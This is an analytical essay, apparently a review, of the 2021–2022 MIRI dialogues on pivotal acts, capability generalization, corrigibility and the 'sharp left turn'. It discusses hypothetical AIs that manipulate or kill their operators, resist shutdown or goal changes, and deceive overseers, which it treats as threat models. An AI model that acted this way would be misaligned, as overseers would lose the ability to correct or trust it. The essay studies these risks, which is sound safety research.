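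Yudkowsky did not think it helped that an AI might need only a little planning ability. He said that someone in the 16th century who asked for a single mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as someone who asked for a hundred million, because the hard part is having the means to make any. Ngo replied that an AI could have a little skill at causing things to happen, and that how much it had might depend on its training data. The two could not resolve this by argument, but experiments on trained models can provide evidence.

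DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein will take from its chemical sequence. On September 8, Ngo asked what separated this from designing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a great deal. If designing protein factories that built smaller factories that built tiny machines required nothing different in kind from protein folding, people could perhaps do it with a hypothetical AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not believe this, but he called a nanotechnology designer made of shallow patterns one of the more plausible miracles that people could describe in advance.

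Yudkowsky also wondered whether an AI might build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with specialized skills and no general ability to learn. But he noted that no animal smelts iron to make itself claws, even though iron claws would be useful. He admitted, though, that animals are an unreliable guide, since AIs play chess and no animal does. Ngo pointed out that some things, such as wheels, are hard for evolution and easy for engineers, and that people could fill in the gaps in a less general AI's abilities. Yudkowsky replied, "Perhaps, but not by default". He based this on the generalization claim, giving the example of an AI that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones.

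A text predictor would avoid this problem if people could get a pivotal act by asking it to continue the right document. Yudkowsky replied that this would be an attempt to get general intelligence by predicting text about deep reasoning, which "doesn't actually help". To predict a solution nobody has discovered, a program must somehow find it. Christiano was more hopeful about imitation. He thought the previous five years of language models had made it perhaps 50-50 that training AI to imitate human thought would still be economically competitive when AI transformed the world. He also mentioned methods between copying a person's individual reasoning steps and training only on outcomes. If he was right, the first AI strong enough to matter might reason more like a person and be easier to follow, but this would not make it weak.

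### An AI that does alignment research

Ngo cared most about one candidate, an AI that made progress on alignment faster than people could. He expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower tasks such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. At the start of the first debate, he said he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because AIs would at some point do most of the work.

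Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was among the worst things to ask of an AI. The AI would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He argued that if people could make an AI safe enough for that, they should use it for a different pivotal act that needed less alignment. He also thought the plan was circular, because an AI that people can trust to build an aligned AI must already be aligned.

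Ngo replied that alignment research seemed safer because it meant solving an intellectual problem, not acting on the world. Yudkowsky said that every output acts on the world, whatever the programmers call it. He argued that a text channel is enough for a powerful mind to do harm if it is thinking about a subject in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. He expected the first alignment method that worked in practice, if any did, to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need to think about.

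On September 8, Ngo asked whether training could at least get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanosystems is lethal if it spends 1% of its effort on how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought.

Ngo also suggested that the AI might output only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a program that very safely output a plan for saving the world, by printing an instruction telling Ngo to do it. He argued that if a useful plan was hard to find because it depended on understanding and steering many complicated things, the AI that found it was dangerous, and that if it was easy to find, people could have thought of it already, and it had not saved them.

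Christiano disputed both parts of this argument. He thought AI would soon be able to make small contributions by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, he wrote, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He agreed that this would not eliminate the problem, because AIs might also fail to solve it. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how well people could check an AI's work, since in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify a good idea than to come up with one.

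The point about checking is strong for mathematics, engineering and most experimental science, but weaker for alignment, because some flaws in a method might appear only in an AI already too powerful to correct. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people might build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so that experience would not force them to solve it until too late. He also agreed that they would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. An AI could still save researchers a great deal of time on whatever they can test. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of alignment they can test, and in 2022 neither man could point to an AI that had done much of this work.

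### What people might do for themselves

Ngo suggested two political uses for AI. It might monitor all potential AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without each worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs that scared the most important leaders into slowing AI down.

Yudkowsky rejected both. He said countries would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work once many people knew how to build AGI, and that the AI would do so little in this plan that people might as well try it now. He then asked readers not to try, because it would backfire. He thought sufficiently compelling arguments amounted to superhuman manipulation. In *AGI Ruin* he also dismissed a milder version, in which people set GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything. He wrote that this would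 be cool but would not stop anyone from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's challenge to try for a treaty now is weaker than it sounds, because a treaty that is impossible while leaders ignore AI might become possible when they fear it. Ngo expected the first AIs of the kind he described to create great wealth and useful science, which would make people take AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky thought there would be little time for that. He guessed that an AGI of oddly human-like ability would be followed in less than five years by one that could destroy the world if someone scaled it up. But governments have sometimes acted faster than that, so the fourth premise depends on pessimism about politics as well as on his estimate of the time available.

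A demonstration need not be manipulative. Researchers who catch an AI trying to deceive its operators could show a government the evidence, which wouldn't require a superhuman talent for persuasion. Yudkowsky could still doubt that the government would respond sensibly.

The participants hardly tested this premise in the logged discussion. Ngo said he was unsure about geopolitics, thought he had more to contribute on how minds work, and considered the subject sensitive to discuss in public. He did object to the argument as a whole when Yudkowsky asked what he knew, as opposed to what he didn't know, that made him think alignment should be achievable. Ngo answered that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". It assumes disaster unless an optimist can name a specific act that prevents it, so the pessimist can win by rejecting proposals one at a time. Yudkowsky offered to discuss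 this, but they agreed to keep the framing for the time being and moved on.

The complaint is fair if the first two premises are in doubt, but if they are true, disaster is the default and it is reasonable to ask what would prevent it.

### One act or many contributions

In June 2022, Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways at once, such as by advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk of unaligned AI. It could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively, presumably by taking those opportunities first. None of these would have to be decisive. In the invented numbers above, each would lower the yearly risk, and together they might keep lowering it until people had a lasting solution.

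Christiano also doubted that a single AI would have nanotechnology while the rest of the world looked much as it did then. He expected that before any AI could overpower humanity that way, other AIs would either have killed people by more mundane means or have radically advanced research and development. He thought early AIs would do impressive engineering by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining those skills in large projects, which would at first involve many people. An AI that could design nanotechnology would then arrive late, in a world that already had powerful AI for defense. This reply too depends on gradual progress, because contributions from other AIs would have no time to accumulate if one group jumped far ahead within weeks.

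Christiano's political objection did not depend on gradual progress. He argued that an AI laboratory powerful enough to take everyone's chips away could also impose any world order it liked, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond. He agreed that a policy of not building powerful AI would be very hard to achieve, and COVID had made him less confident that humanity would rise to such a challenge. But he still gave ordinary policy a much higher chance of success than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving by any means.

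Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the intention to carry out a pivotal act. Some people around him argued, sometimes jokingly, that the best or only way to reduce the risk was to help a team with safe AGI forcibly shut down every other AGI project. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch called their arguments flawed and said that the conclusion harmed institutions that adopted it. In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he agreed that humanity should change course substantially to become safer, but objected to getting the whole change from a single person, institution or AI. He wrote that many acts by many institutions would take more coordination but might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

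If a group plans to take control of AI by force, its rivals have reason to hurry and not to cooperate. A belief in pivotal acts could therefore shorten the window and make everyone in it less careful, which would make the first two premises truer. These harmful side effects would not by themselves make a pivotal act unnecessary.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments under Critch's post that he had chosen to talk about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such plans are. He wrote that vague proposals sound less scary, and that nobody could judge whether Critch had a less scary proposal until Critch made it more specific. He asked who would control the AI drones in one version, and whether the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a process must be gentler than an act, but it doesn't show that a process would fail.

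Bensinger was more flexible in the comments on the same post. He said people should obviously choose a pivotal process if the search for a way out showed that one was most likely to succeed. He welcomed discussion of such processes but did not want people to shun the idea of pivotal acts. He refused to limit the search to processes in advance because he thought humanity was so far from treating the problem seriously that its current course had a negligible chance of turning out well. On this version of MIRI's view, the third premise no longer requires one group to do everything, but the claim that no weak AI would be enough remains.

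Part of the disagreement is about the word "act". *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defense system" instead. This term doesn't specify what form the defense would take, but the AI must still be capable enough to provide it, which is what a defender of the fifth premise needs.

### What DeepMind's alignment researchers thought

In August 2022 Vika, a member of DeepMind's alignment team, published the opinions of eight of its researchers on all 43 items of *AGI Ruin*, and later added the post to the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022). The eight answered anonymously and spoke only for themselves. They disagreed with item 6, on the need for a pivotal act, more than with almost any other item. Items 4, 5 and 7 were among those that divided them most.

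Some of them explained their ratings in written comments. The table counts these, with "mostly agree" as agreement and "mostly disagree" as disagreement.

| Item of *AGI Ruin* | Agree | Unclear | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Building a very weak AI isn't enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. Someone must perform a pivotal act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. No weak pivotal act exists | 3 | 0 | 1 |

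The three respondents who agreed with item 7 all attached conditions. One agreed only if a pivotal act means a sudden, powerful move that changes everything, and another only if it has to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. Under such strict definitions, the item is nearly true by definition, and the disagreement is instead about whether the world needs such an act. In its summary, the team accepted that someone has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a few people must do it in a single act. Several respondents thought people might end it by cooperating, perhaps with the help of fairly narrow AI.

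The longest comment on item 6 reversed Yudkowsky's picture of a small group saving the world from everyone else. The respondent expected a small group to want to build a very ambitious and dangerous AGI, and most of humanity to prefer more limited systems that could still produce great wealth. On that view, the best use of AI is to help the majority get what it wants, for example through better regulation.

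Eight people from one company are not a representative sample. Some gave their opinions based on short summaries of Yudkowsky's items, though all had read the original list at some point. They often agreed with an item as written but disagreed about how much danger it implied. The pattern is still informative, because the same people largely agreed that a sufficiently capable unaligned AI could easily take over, and that an AI's abilities spread beyond the tasks its builders want. They agreed with Yudkowsky more about what powerful AI would be like than about what people could do about it. About a year later, Vika was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because governments had begun to work on AGI and many more people had publicly acknowledged the risk.

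## The argument that dangerous abilities appear however an AI is trained

The generalization claim is that whatever makes an AI very good at hard tasks also makes it good at dangerous ones. If Yudkowsky was right that only a powerful AI could stop a careless rival, people might want one that is powerful only at its job, such as a superb engineer that is bad at outwitting its operators. The claim implies that training will not produce such an AI by default. Parts of the argument follow from definitions, but others depend on a comparison with human evolution or on guesses about which solutions training finds first.

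MIRI called the dangerous kind of thinking "consequentialism", a word that usually names a theory of ethics. In MIRI's sense, a system is consequentialist if it selects outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, whether or not it is ethical or conscious. In his September 12 notes on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares wrote that Yudkowsky considered this an obvious background fact, and that the conversation stayed on it because so many people disagreed.

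### Red cars and blue cars

On September 5, 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well without coming close to building one that drives blue cars well, because any pattern that training finds for steering a red car also works for a blue one. Engineers might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. Item 8 of *AGI Ruin* repeats the example and adds that the methods training finds most easily for problems people want solved will readily carry over to problems they would rather leave unsolved.

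The example explains the claim but is not evidence for it, because paint is known to have nothing to do with steering, while nobody knew in 2021 how much designing a molecule has in common with deceiving a chemist. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a more general reason on September 8. He said that a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and that patterns that share some structure and solve all of them are easier to find than a separate solution for each. Most search methods would therefore find the shared patterns first. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what training finds first.

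Ngo expressed his doubts most clearly about self-knowledge. He thought an AI might solve scientific problems without knowing that it was an AI or that people were training it. Almost every organism has something like a model of itself, but he expected an AI to acquire one only if training strongly pushed it to. Yudkowsky replied that whether doing science strictly requires an AI to model itself was a separate question from whether training would bring the AI so close to modeling itself that it could start doing so by accident. He worried about the accident, especially if a self-model helped even slightly with the task.

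Yudkowsky accepted that narrow ability was possible. When Ngo summarized him as saying that an AI able to solve difficult tasks "will need to" search in a very general way, he objected that very little is universally necessary. He said that an AI able to drive red cars but not blue ones could exist in principle, but that the first red-car driver found by training would probably drive both. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5, but that in practice they would have neither the textbook nor enough time to work out its contents.

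Because of this qualifier, a single narrow AI can't refute the claim. But the qualifier also turns the claim into a forecast about what engineers will happen to find first. Knowledge of how particular training methods behave is more useful for making that forecast than a general theory of intelligence.

### From handaxes to nuclear power

Yudkowsky's main real-world example was human evolution. In his account, early gains in intelligence may have come from something like sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes. At some point, our ancestors' reproductive success began to depend heavily on outwitting one another. This required them to model other people, and they could use the same ability to model themselves, which made their intelligence much more general. Throughout, they lived on the same savannah and faced the same pressure to leave descendants. The genes that helped them make handaxes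 and outwit rivals also made nuclear engineering possible, although natural selection had never favored anyone for building a reactor.

Ngo had proposed asking how much extra reward an AI that designs nanotechnology would get from learning to model humans, compared with getting better at nanotechnology. If it got little, he thought, training would be unlikely to produce an AI that manipulates people. Yudkowsky answered with the story of the handaxes, arguing that an ability can appear without ever being rewarded in training.

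Ngo and Yudkowsky had already agreed on an important difference between people and networks, which is that people inherit little knowledge through their genes. Ngo called this limit the genetic bottleneck and thought people would have been much worse at new tasks without it. Networks have no such limit. GPT-3's parameters fill hundreds of gigabytes, while the human genome holds less than one, so training can store a great many specialized solutions and has less need of a general one. Yudkowsky called the point valid and said that an AI trained without anything like the bottleneck would plausibly need to reach a higher level of skill before it generalized to taking over the world, at least if its task was something like proving theorems. He still expected profitable tasks, and any that could save the world, to be much more dangerous.

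Ngo's second objection was that evolution selected people strongly for seeking power and only weakly for doing science. They had to survive in a harsh environment and live in groups that rewarded status, and he thought emotions shaped by that history drive most of what they pursue. He inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought people would overestimate the difference in difficulty until they knew what the two abilities have in common. He also said that removing five reasons why something would go wrong helps little if two harder ones remain.

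Christiano considered natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training a network, mostly because people can deliberately shape the training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he proposed animal breeding as a better one. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behavior. He thought that if the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding program, it would plausibly fail only once abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

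Breeding addresses a different part of Yudkowsky's argument. It gives no reason to think that a breeder could raise brilliant chemists who were unable to lie, but it does suggest that the breeder could raise brilliant chemists who seldom lied. *AGI Ruin* used evolution for that question too, noting that natural selection favored only the spread of genes yet produced creatures that use contraception. Yudkowsky defended the comparison there by arguing that evolution is the only known process of this kind to have produced general intelligence. The comparison is therefore worth taking seriously, but evolution is still only one case, and he and Ngo had agreed that it exaggerates, in at least one way, how far a network's abilities should spread.

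### A plan that works

Yudkowsky wanted Ngo to see the danger as coming from the task rather than from any special feature of the mind performing it. He said his own understanding came partly from an unpublished story he had written about time travel in a universe where history must be consistent. In the story, events had to happen in a way that led the traveler to go back and cause them. Nobody planned the deaths of the people who built the time machine, but they died because they would otherwise have stopped the traveler from leaving.

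He later told people to picture an AI that wants paperclips as a broken time machine, which has no thoughts and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, it emits outputs that kill them. He granted that no AI would be this powerful, since a time machine could also pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery.

The conclusion about the time machine is a correct deduction. Applying it to an AI also requires assuming that the AI considers nearly every possible output and ranks them all by one result. Ngo was asking how a program arrives at its plans and which ones it never considers, which the thought experiment leaves out. He told Yudkowsky that for extremely capable systems one probably does have to reason from the task alone, but he was interested in systems just intelligent enough to do research that humans cannot.

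The cat they discussed on September 8 is closer to a real AI. A cat catches mice from many different starting positions, so its brain must find movements that end with a caught mouse. Yudkowsky thought someone could still inspect its neurons one by one without finding a search. Each success or failure adjusts many small parts of the brain, and later the cat just looks up the adjusted patterns, which all happen to direct it toward the mouse. The example supports his view that goal pursuit doesn't require explicit planning. But it fits poorly with his view of GPT-3, because if stored patterns can together make a cat hunt, then calling a network a heap of shallow patterns doesn't show that it pursues no goal.

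Ngo then described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan, and suggested giving it only hypothetical situations. He thought such a system would reason about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that the planner might be noticeably less dangerous, but he had doubts. Training might not produce a system that cared only about hypothetical cases, just as evolution did not produce people who care only about spreading their genes. A plan that would corrupt its readers in an imaginary situation might also corrupt the real people reading it. And if someone typed in the real situation, the planner would become the dangerous system without any internal change.

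Soares remarked that readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed there was one, but said a single line of code separated the two. This is a strong reason to keep such a planner away from careless people. It does not show that the planner would do anything by itself, because a person has to add the line of code. But anyone who wanted to save the world with the planner would have to add that line, and would then depend on the plan being good.

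Yudkowsky also doubted that a planner's effort would divide neatly into 99% on the problem and 1% on manipulating people, as Ngo had hoped. He said a paperclip time machine does not have some outputs for making paperclips and others for deceiving the people nearby, because all of them are just outputs that lead to paperclips. Ngo agreed that the two were not different in kind. He compared them to moving around and thinking, which are both things people do, although evolution has given us a significant internal division between them. Neither man showed whether training could create a similar division in a network, which would have to be tested by training networks and examining them.

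Shah helped clarify what "the plan itself is dangerous" meant. In the November log that MIRI published, he asked whether Soares, if made much more intelligent, could write a plan to help an alien civilization while leaving the aliens free to correct it. Soares said he could, but wouldn't be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger required a badly motivated planner. Reading a bad planner's output adds little safety, because a superintelligence can choose a plan that looks fine but serves its own ends. Soares agreed that having a powerful optimizer that only produced correctable plans for whatever goal people gave it would solve most of the problem. He thought aiming the optimizer was the hard part. The argument that the ability to make strong plans is dangerous therefore also depends on the claim that its builders won't be able to aim it.

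### Five apples and two oranges

Yudkowsky thought that training for difficult work tends to make a system behave as though it had a consistent goal. He gave the example of someone who trades five apples for two oranges on Monday, then trades the two oranges for four apples on Tuesday. They have lost an apple and gained nothing, and if they do this every week, they lose 52 apples a year.

Let an apple be worth 1 and an orange be worth $v$. The first trade makes sense only if $2v \geq 5$, so an orange must be worth at least 2.5 apples. The second makes sense only if $4 \geq 2v$, so an orange must be worth at most 2. No value of $v$ satisfies both. A trader who always used the same $v$ would never make both trades, so would never lose an apple this way. If training penalizes the loss, it pushes the system toward trading as if $v$ were fixed.

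In a discussion with Ngo on September 8, Yudkowsky compared the result to a long calculation. A person doing arithmetic can't check each statement against all the numbers, but the last line is still true if every step obeys the local rules. He thought many small corrections could similarly make a mind's parts work together without anything inside the mind enforcing it. He said several mathematical theorems pointed to the same structure, a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

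The arithmetic holds for any trader, but it doesn't determine what the trader wants. A trader with $v = 1$ collects apples and one with $v = 3$ collects oranges. Both are consistent, as is a trader who refuses every offer. The example also assumes that the trader's tastes stay the same from Monday to Tuesday. Someone who is sick of oranges by Tuesday may be glad to get four apples. And any behavior fits some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches, an example Shah mentioned in passing. Consistent trades imply that an AI will pursue large goals in the world only if we also assume that its training rewards large effects on the world and that it values the same things in new situations.

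Ngo pressed on this last point when he and Yudkowsky met again on September 14. He said that people pursue goals in environments unlike the one they evolved in only because they can reflect on their goals or because the environments are similar enough. Yudkowsky said this was false. He argued that the human brain is large but the structure that makes its parts work together is simple, and that simple patterns carry over even where the similarity is weak. He gave no measurement of that simplicity, and probably no one could have made one in 2021.

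Ngo also pointed out that humans are inconsistent in many ways, so an AI slightly above human level might be too, perhaps in ways its trainers had chosen. Yudkowsky thought such quirks begin to fade among the most capable people. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility and was not too absorbed in his work to have political opinions, but one mathematician is weak evidence for how networks will develop. Yudkowsky's better reply was that a pivotal act would take an AI noticeably better than any human at engineering, so Ngo's quirks might stop protecting people before an AI was capable enough to perform one.

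Yudkowsky and Ngo's underlying disagreement in these exchanges was about how to judge an abstract theory. In comments in MIRI's published log, Yudkowsky wrote that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of ideas, and that it is a mistake to expect both to yield predictions as bold as the existence of Neptune. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he thought was too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. Since Yudkowsky found the full concept so hard to explain, Ngo asked for impressive advance predictions instead. Yudkowsky's distinction is a fair defense of the mathematics of utility. But the claim that trained networks will come to resemble that mathematics is more like Newton's theory, and it needs the kind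 of evidence Ngo requested.

### Why a good plan resists correction

Soares also used his comparison between workable plans and lasers to explain why a capable AI might resist being switched off. To hit a small, distant target, a plan must overcome obstacles, like a laser that could refocus when fog scatters its light and change direction when a mirror deflects it. Shutting the AI down is like fog, and changing its goal is like a mirror. People want the plan to overcome every obstacle except shutdown and goal changes, which Soares considered a very unnatural request.

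His example of a plan that overcomes obstacles was a set of instructions for founding a company that would succeed almost every time. To be that reliable, the instructions would have to explain how to deal with rivals, perhaps including how to find a competitor's psychological weak points. They would be alarming no matter who wrote them. They would also serve almost any purpose, because the founder could spend the money on anything.

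Yudkowsky uses "corrigibility" for the property people want, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. MIRI had tried to describe mathematically an agent that would accept shutdown without either preventing it or trying to bring it about. Soares told Shah, in the log MIRI published, that the researchers had hoped to show that corrigibility only appeared to conflict with effective planning, but had failed. Some of their proposed agents would try to persuade people to shut them down, and others would bet at absurd odds that nobody would. *AGI Ruin* compares training an AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The training might work on familiar sums, but Yudkowsky expected it to fail on new ones.

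*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives MIRI's failure little weight, because Christiano thought that very few people had worked on the problem and that MIRI probably could not have solved most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. The laser analogy also has a gap. A guided missile corrects for wind and still blows up when its operators send a self-destruct signal, because engineers built the signal to work from outside the guidance system. Yudkowsky could answer that a missile has no knowledge of the signal. The analogy is therefore most convincing for an AI that understands its operators and prioritizes reaching its target over anything they might say.

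### What follows for text prediction

Ngo thought that a system trained mainly on prediction would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky repeated the red-car argument in objecting to a pivotal act made of predicted text. He argued that some human text records people working out difficult plans, and that a program that predicted such text perfectly would need to be able to work out the plans itself.

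Item 32 of *AGI Ruin* argues that a system that imitates human words will either be too shallow to be powerful or contain an intelligence that is figuring out the humans. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* disputes the claim about shallowness. Christiano wrote that even if language shows only the surface of thought, an AI might learn much of how to think by predicting people, because prediction gives feedback so quickly. If so, imitation could produce a strong AI that still understands roughly what humans understand.

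Christiano, though one of the critics, partly agreed with the second half. He thought an AI would learn an accurate model of its surroundings more reliably than it would learn a habit such as being nice. Even if the AI trained only on examples of what a person would do when trying to be nice, he expected it to eventually learn to predict whatever physical process produced the examples.

None of this shows that a good predictor would scheme. To predict a murderer's diary, a program has to model how murderers think, but it can do that without having the goal of killing anyone. Codex had already shown that a program can have an ability without using it, since it followed bad code in a prompt with more bad code even when it was able to write better. The dilemma supports the generalization claim only as it applies to abilities. What a text predictor would do with those abilities depends on how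 people use it and what further training they give it.

### Whether good behavior would spread too

In the log MIRI published, Shah reversed Yudkowsky's example on November 6, saying Yudkowsky would rightly reject the argument that robots trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. He asked why, then, we should assume that an AI trained to behave well in safe situations will behave badly in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky agreed that some things can carry over to situations far from training, as people's abilities carried over from the savannah to outer space. He expected skill at reaching goals to carry over, but not corrigibility.

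Soares's reason, given the next day, was that every problem an AI faces rewards the patterns of thought useful for solving problems, so training teaches them repeatedly. He said the values people want it to have are not contained in the problems, have no simple boundary and are much further from what training measures. *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that training can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but a system with the wrong goal can score as well as one with the right goal on every test its trainers think of.

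Shah answered that the problem a language model is trained to solve contains a lot of human values. A program that predicts what people write on the internet must learn a good deal about what they approve of, and training on human judgments is fairly close to training on human values. This is a good reply to Soares's claim that the problems don't contain human values. But Shah admitted that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. He said that even if trainers could reward exactly the right goal, the AI might learn a different one that had matched it in every situation so far.

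He concluded that we could not be confident either that this sort of training was safe or that it was unsafe. He could imagine an uncharitable explanation for MIRI's confidence, that its researchers assumed the worst wherever they lacked a firm argument for safety, but he did not think it was true. Yudkowsky replied that rockets blow up because the forces in them are large compared with the strength of the materials. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, it does not come back in better condition than they expected. This comparison is a reason to expect early failures. But rocket engineers eventually succeed after seeing some rockets explode, so the comparison implies disaster only if the first serious AI failure leaves no chance to try again.

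Ngo had earlier suggested obedience as a goal. He thought that rewarding an AI for obedience across a large amount of data might make that goal about as strong as the human survival instinct, which people sometimes override but which he considered a good start. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize the spread of one's genes, which people do not have. Ngo pointed out that evolution could hardly have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness, because they could not understand the concept, whereas an AI could have read about obedience. Yudkowsky still expected hard training to produce things that merely correlated with the rewarded behavior, and he thought paperclips would be a much easier goal to instill than obedience.

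In a 2022 chat with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, raised the example of human moral learning. A child whose parents punish small thefts could learn not to steal, or could learn not to get caught. Many children learn, at least partly, not to steal, and as adults they don't commit clever thefts that their parents never thought to forbid. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had prepared human brains to absorb morals from the people around them, and that a neural network has no such preparation. That difference limits what the example can prove, but the example does show that good behavior can survive a large increase in ability. Only evidence from trained models can show whether text written by people with that preparation can substitute for it.

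### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AIs would at some point begin to work very well far outside the situations they were trained in, including in areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He called this the "sharp left turn" and thought an AI's alignment would predictably not carry over with its abilities. He said he was summarizing the point, not arguing for it. In a follow-up post, he added that the turn would probably break many of the safeguards that had worked until then, and he criticized research at the time for neglecting it.

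The predicted disaster requires an AI's abilities to improve faster than both its good behavior and people's attempts to repair that behavior. This would not happen if the abilities spread widely but slowly enough for people to keep correcting the AI, or if its good behavior jumped along with its abilities. *AGI Ruin* cites evolution for this too: human behavior stopped tracking genetic fitness late, during a burst of technology that was very fast by evolution's standards.

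Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one large transfer from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so at a high level it need not rely on lessons it learned only at a low one. He thought Yudkowsky was confidently claiming that the nature of AI was about to change a great deal. He also thought Yudkowsky's arguments about behavior outside training were often roughly right, but too imprecise to support a chain of several inferences. However, continued training helps only while people can tell good results from bad ones, and Yudkowsky expected them to lose that ability once an AI could deceive them.

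*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* describes a more gradual route to much the same danger. It predicts that trained systems will learn to choose actions by representing plans, outcomes and values, and will acquire goals that apply in a widening range of new environments. It divides this process into phases without sharp boundaries and predicts that new problems will emerge in each. If this is right, MIRI could be right about much of the rest even if the change isn't sudden, and researchers would have more chance to study each problem before the next appeared.

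A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. It considers evolution a poor analogy and sets out the case that alignment generalizes further than ability. That case has some force while people direct the learning, because it is often easier to recognize a good result than to produce one. A patient can tell they have recovered, for example, without knowing how to cure the illness. The outlook is worse for an AI that learns by itself, as human scientists do, by checking whether ideas are consistent with each other. Such an AI could use that test to extend its knowledge far beyond what people had checked, but consistent ideas can still serve a bad goal. The review is mostly pessimistic, and argues that the danger depends less on whether an AI can reason well than on how much it learns without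 anyone checking what it does with the knowledge.

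## Forecasts made in the dialogues and how they turned out

Ngo asked Yudkowsky for impressive advance predictions and got few, because Yudkowsky thought most of the future was unpredictable. Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything. The participants still made enough dated forecasts between September 2021 and February 2022 to compare their views with events. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano about mathematics and about how fast AI methods would improve, while Christiano was closer about investment and about one result that Yudkowsky mistook for a great leap. Their biggest disagreement, over what happens once AI reaches human level, has not been resolved.

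### Smooth progress or missing ideas

On September 21, 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky compared what they expected from later GPTs. Christiano said he did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality". It often seemed not to understand what was going on, but he expected this problem to fade until the models seemed like rather dim people, and he expected them to keep improving after that. Yudkowsky also expected the problem to fade, "but with there having been a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers".

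Christiano relied on two rules of thumb, which he gave in his logged discussion with Yudkowsky on November 4. Giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and many people usually work on a problem when a solution would be worth a lot of money. Because AI that could transform the world would be worth an enormous amount, he expected slightly worse but already valuable systems to come first. In a 2018 essay, he had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of $2^{1/4}-1$, or about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate.

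Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed that essay on September 14. Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse AI would come first, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain machinery but less than 10% of our effect on the environment. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron produces $k$ more on average. After 10,000 rounds, $k = 0.999$ leaves about 0.005% of the original number of neutrons, while $k = 1.001$ gives about 22,000 times the original number. He expected world economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

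The arithmetic shows that a tiny change in a feedback loop can have a huge effect, but not that AI has such a threshold near human ability. Christiano also expected people and AIs together to improve AI faster than AIs alone, so progress would speed up before AI could sustain it without help.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought their own view already fit the ordinary world, which made it hard to find a bet. Like Christiano, Yudkowsky expected a graph that had risen steadily for years to rise again the next year. He expected surprises somewhere but could not say where. When the two discussed this again with Cotra soon afterwards, she suggested choosing a basket of tests and betting on how many would improve faster than the trend. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle the terms.

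### What came due by 2024

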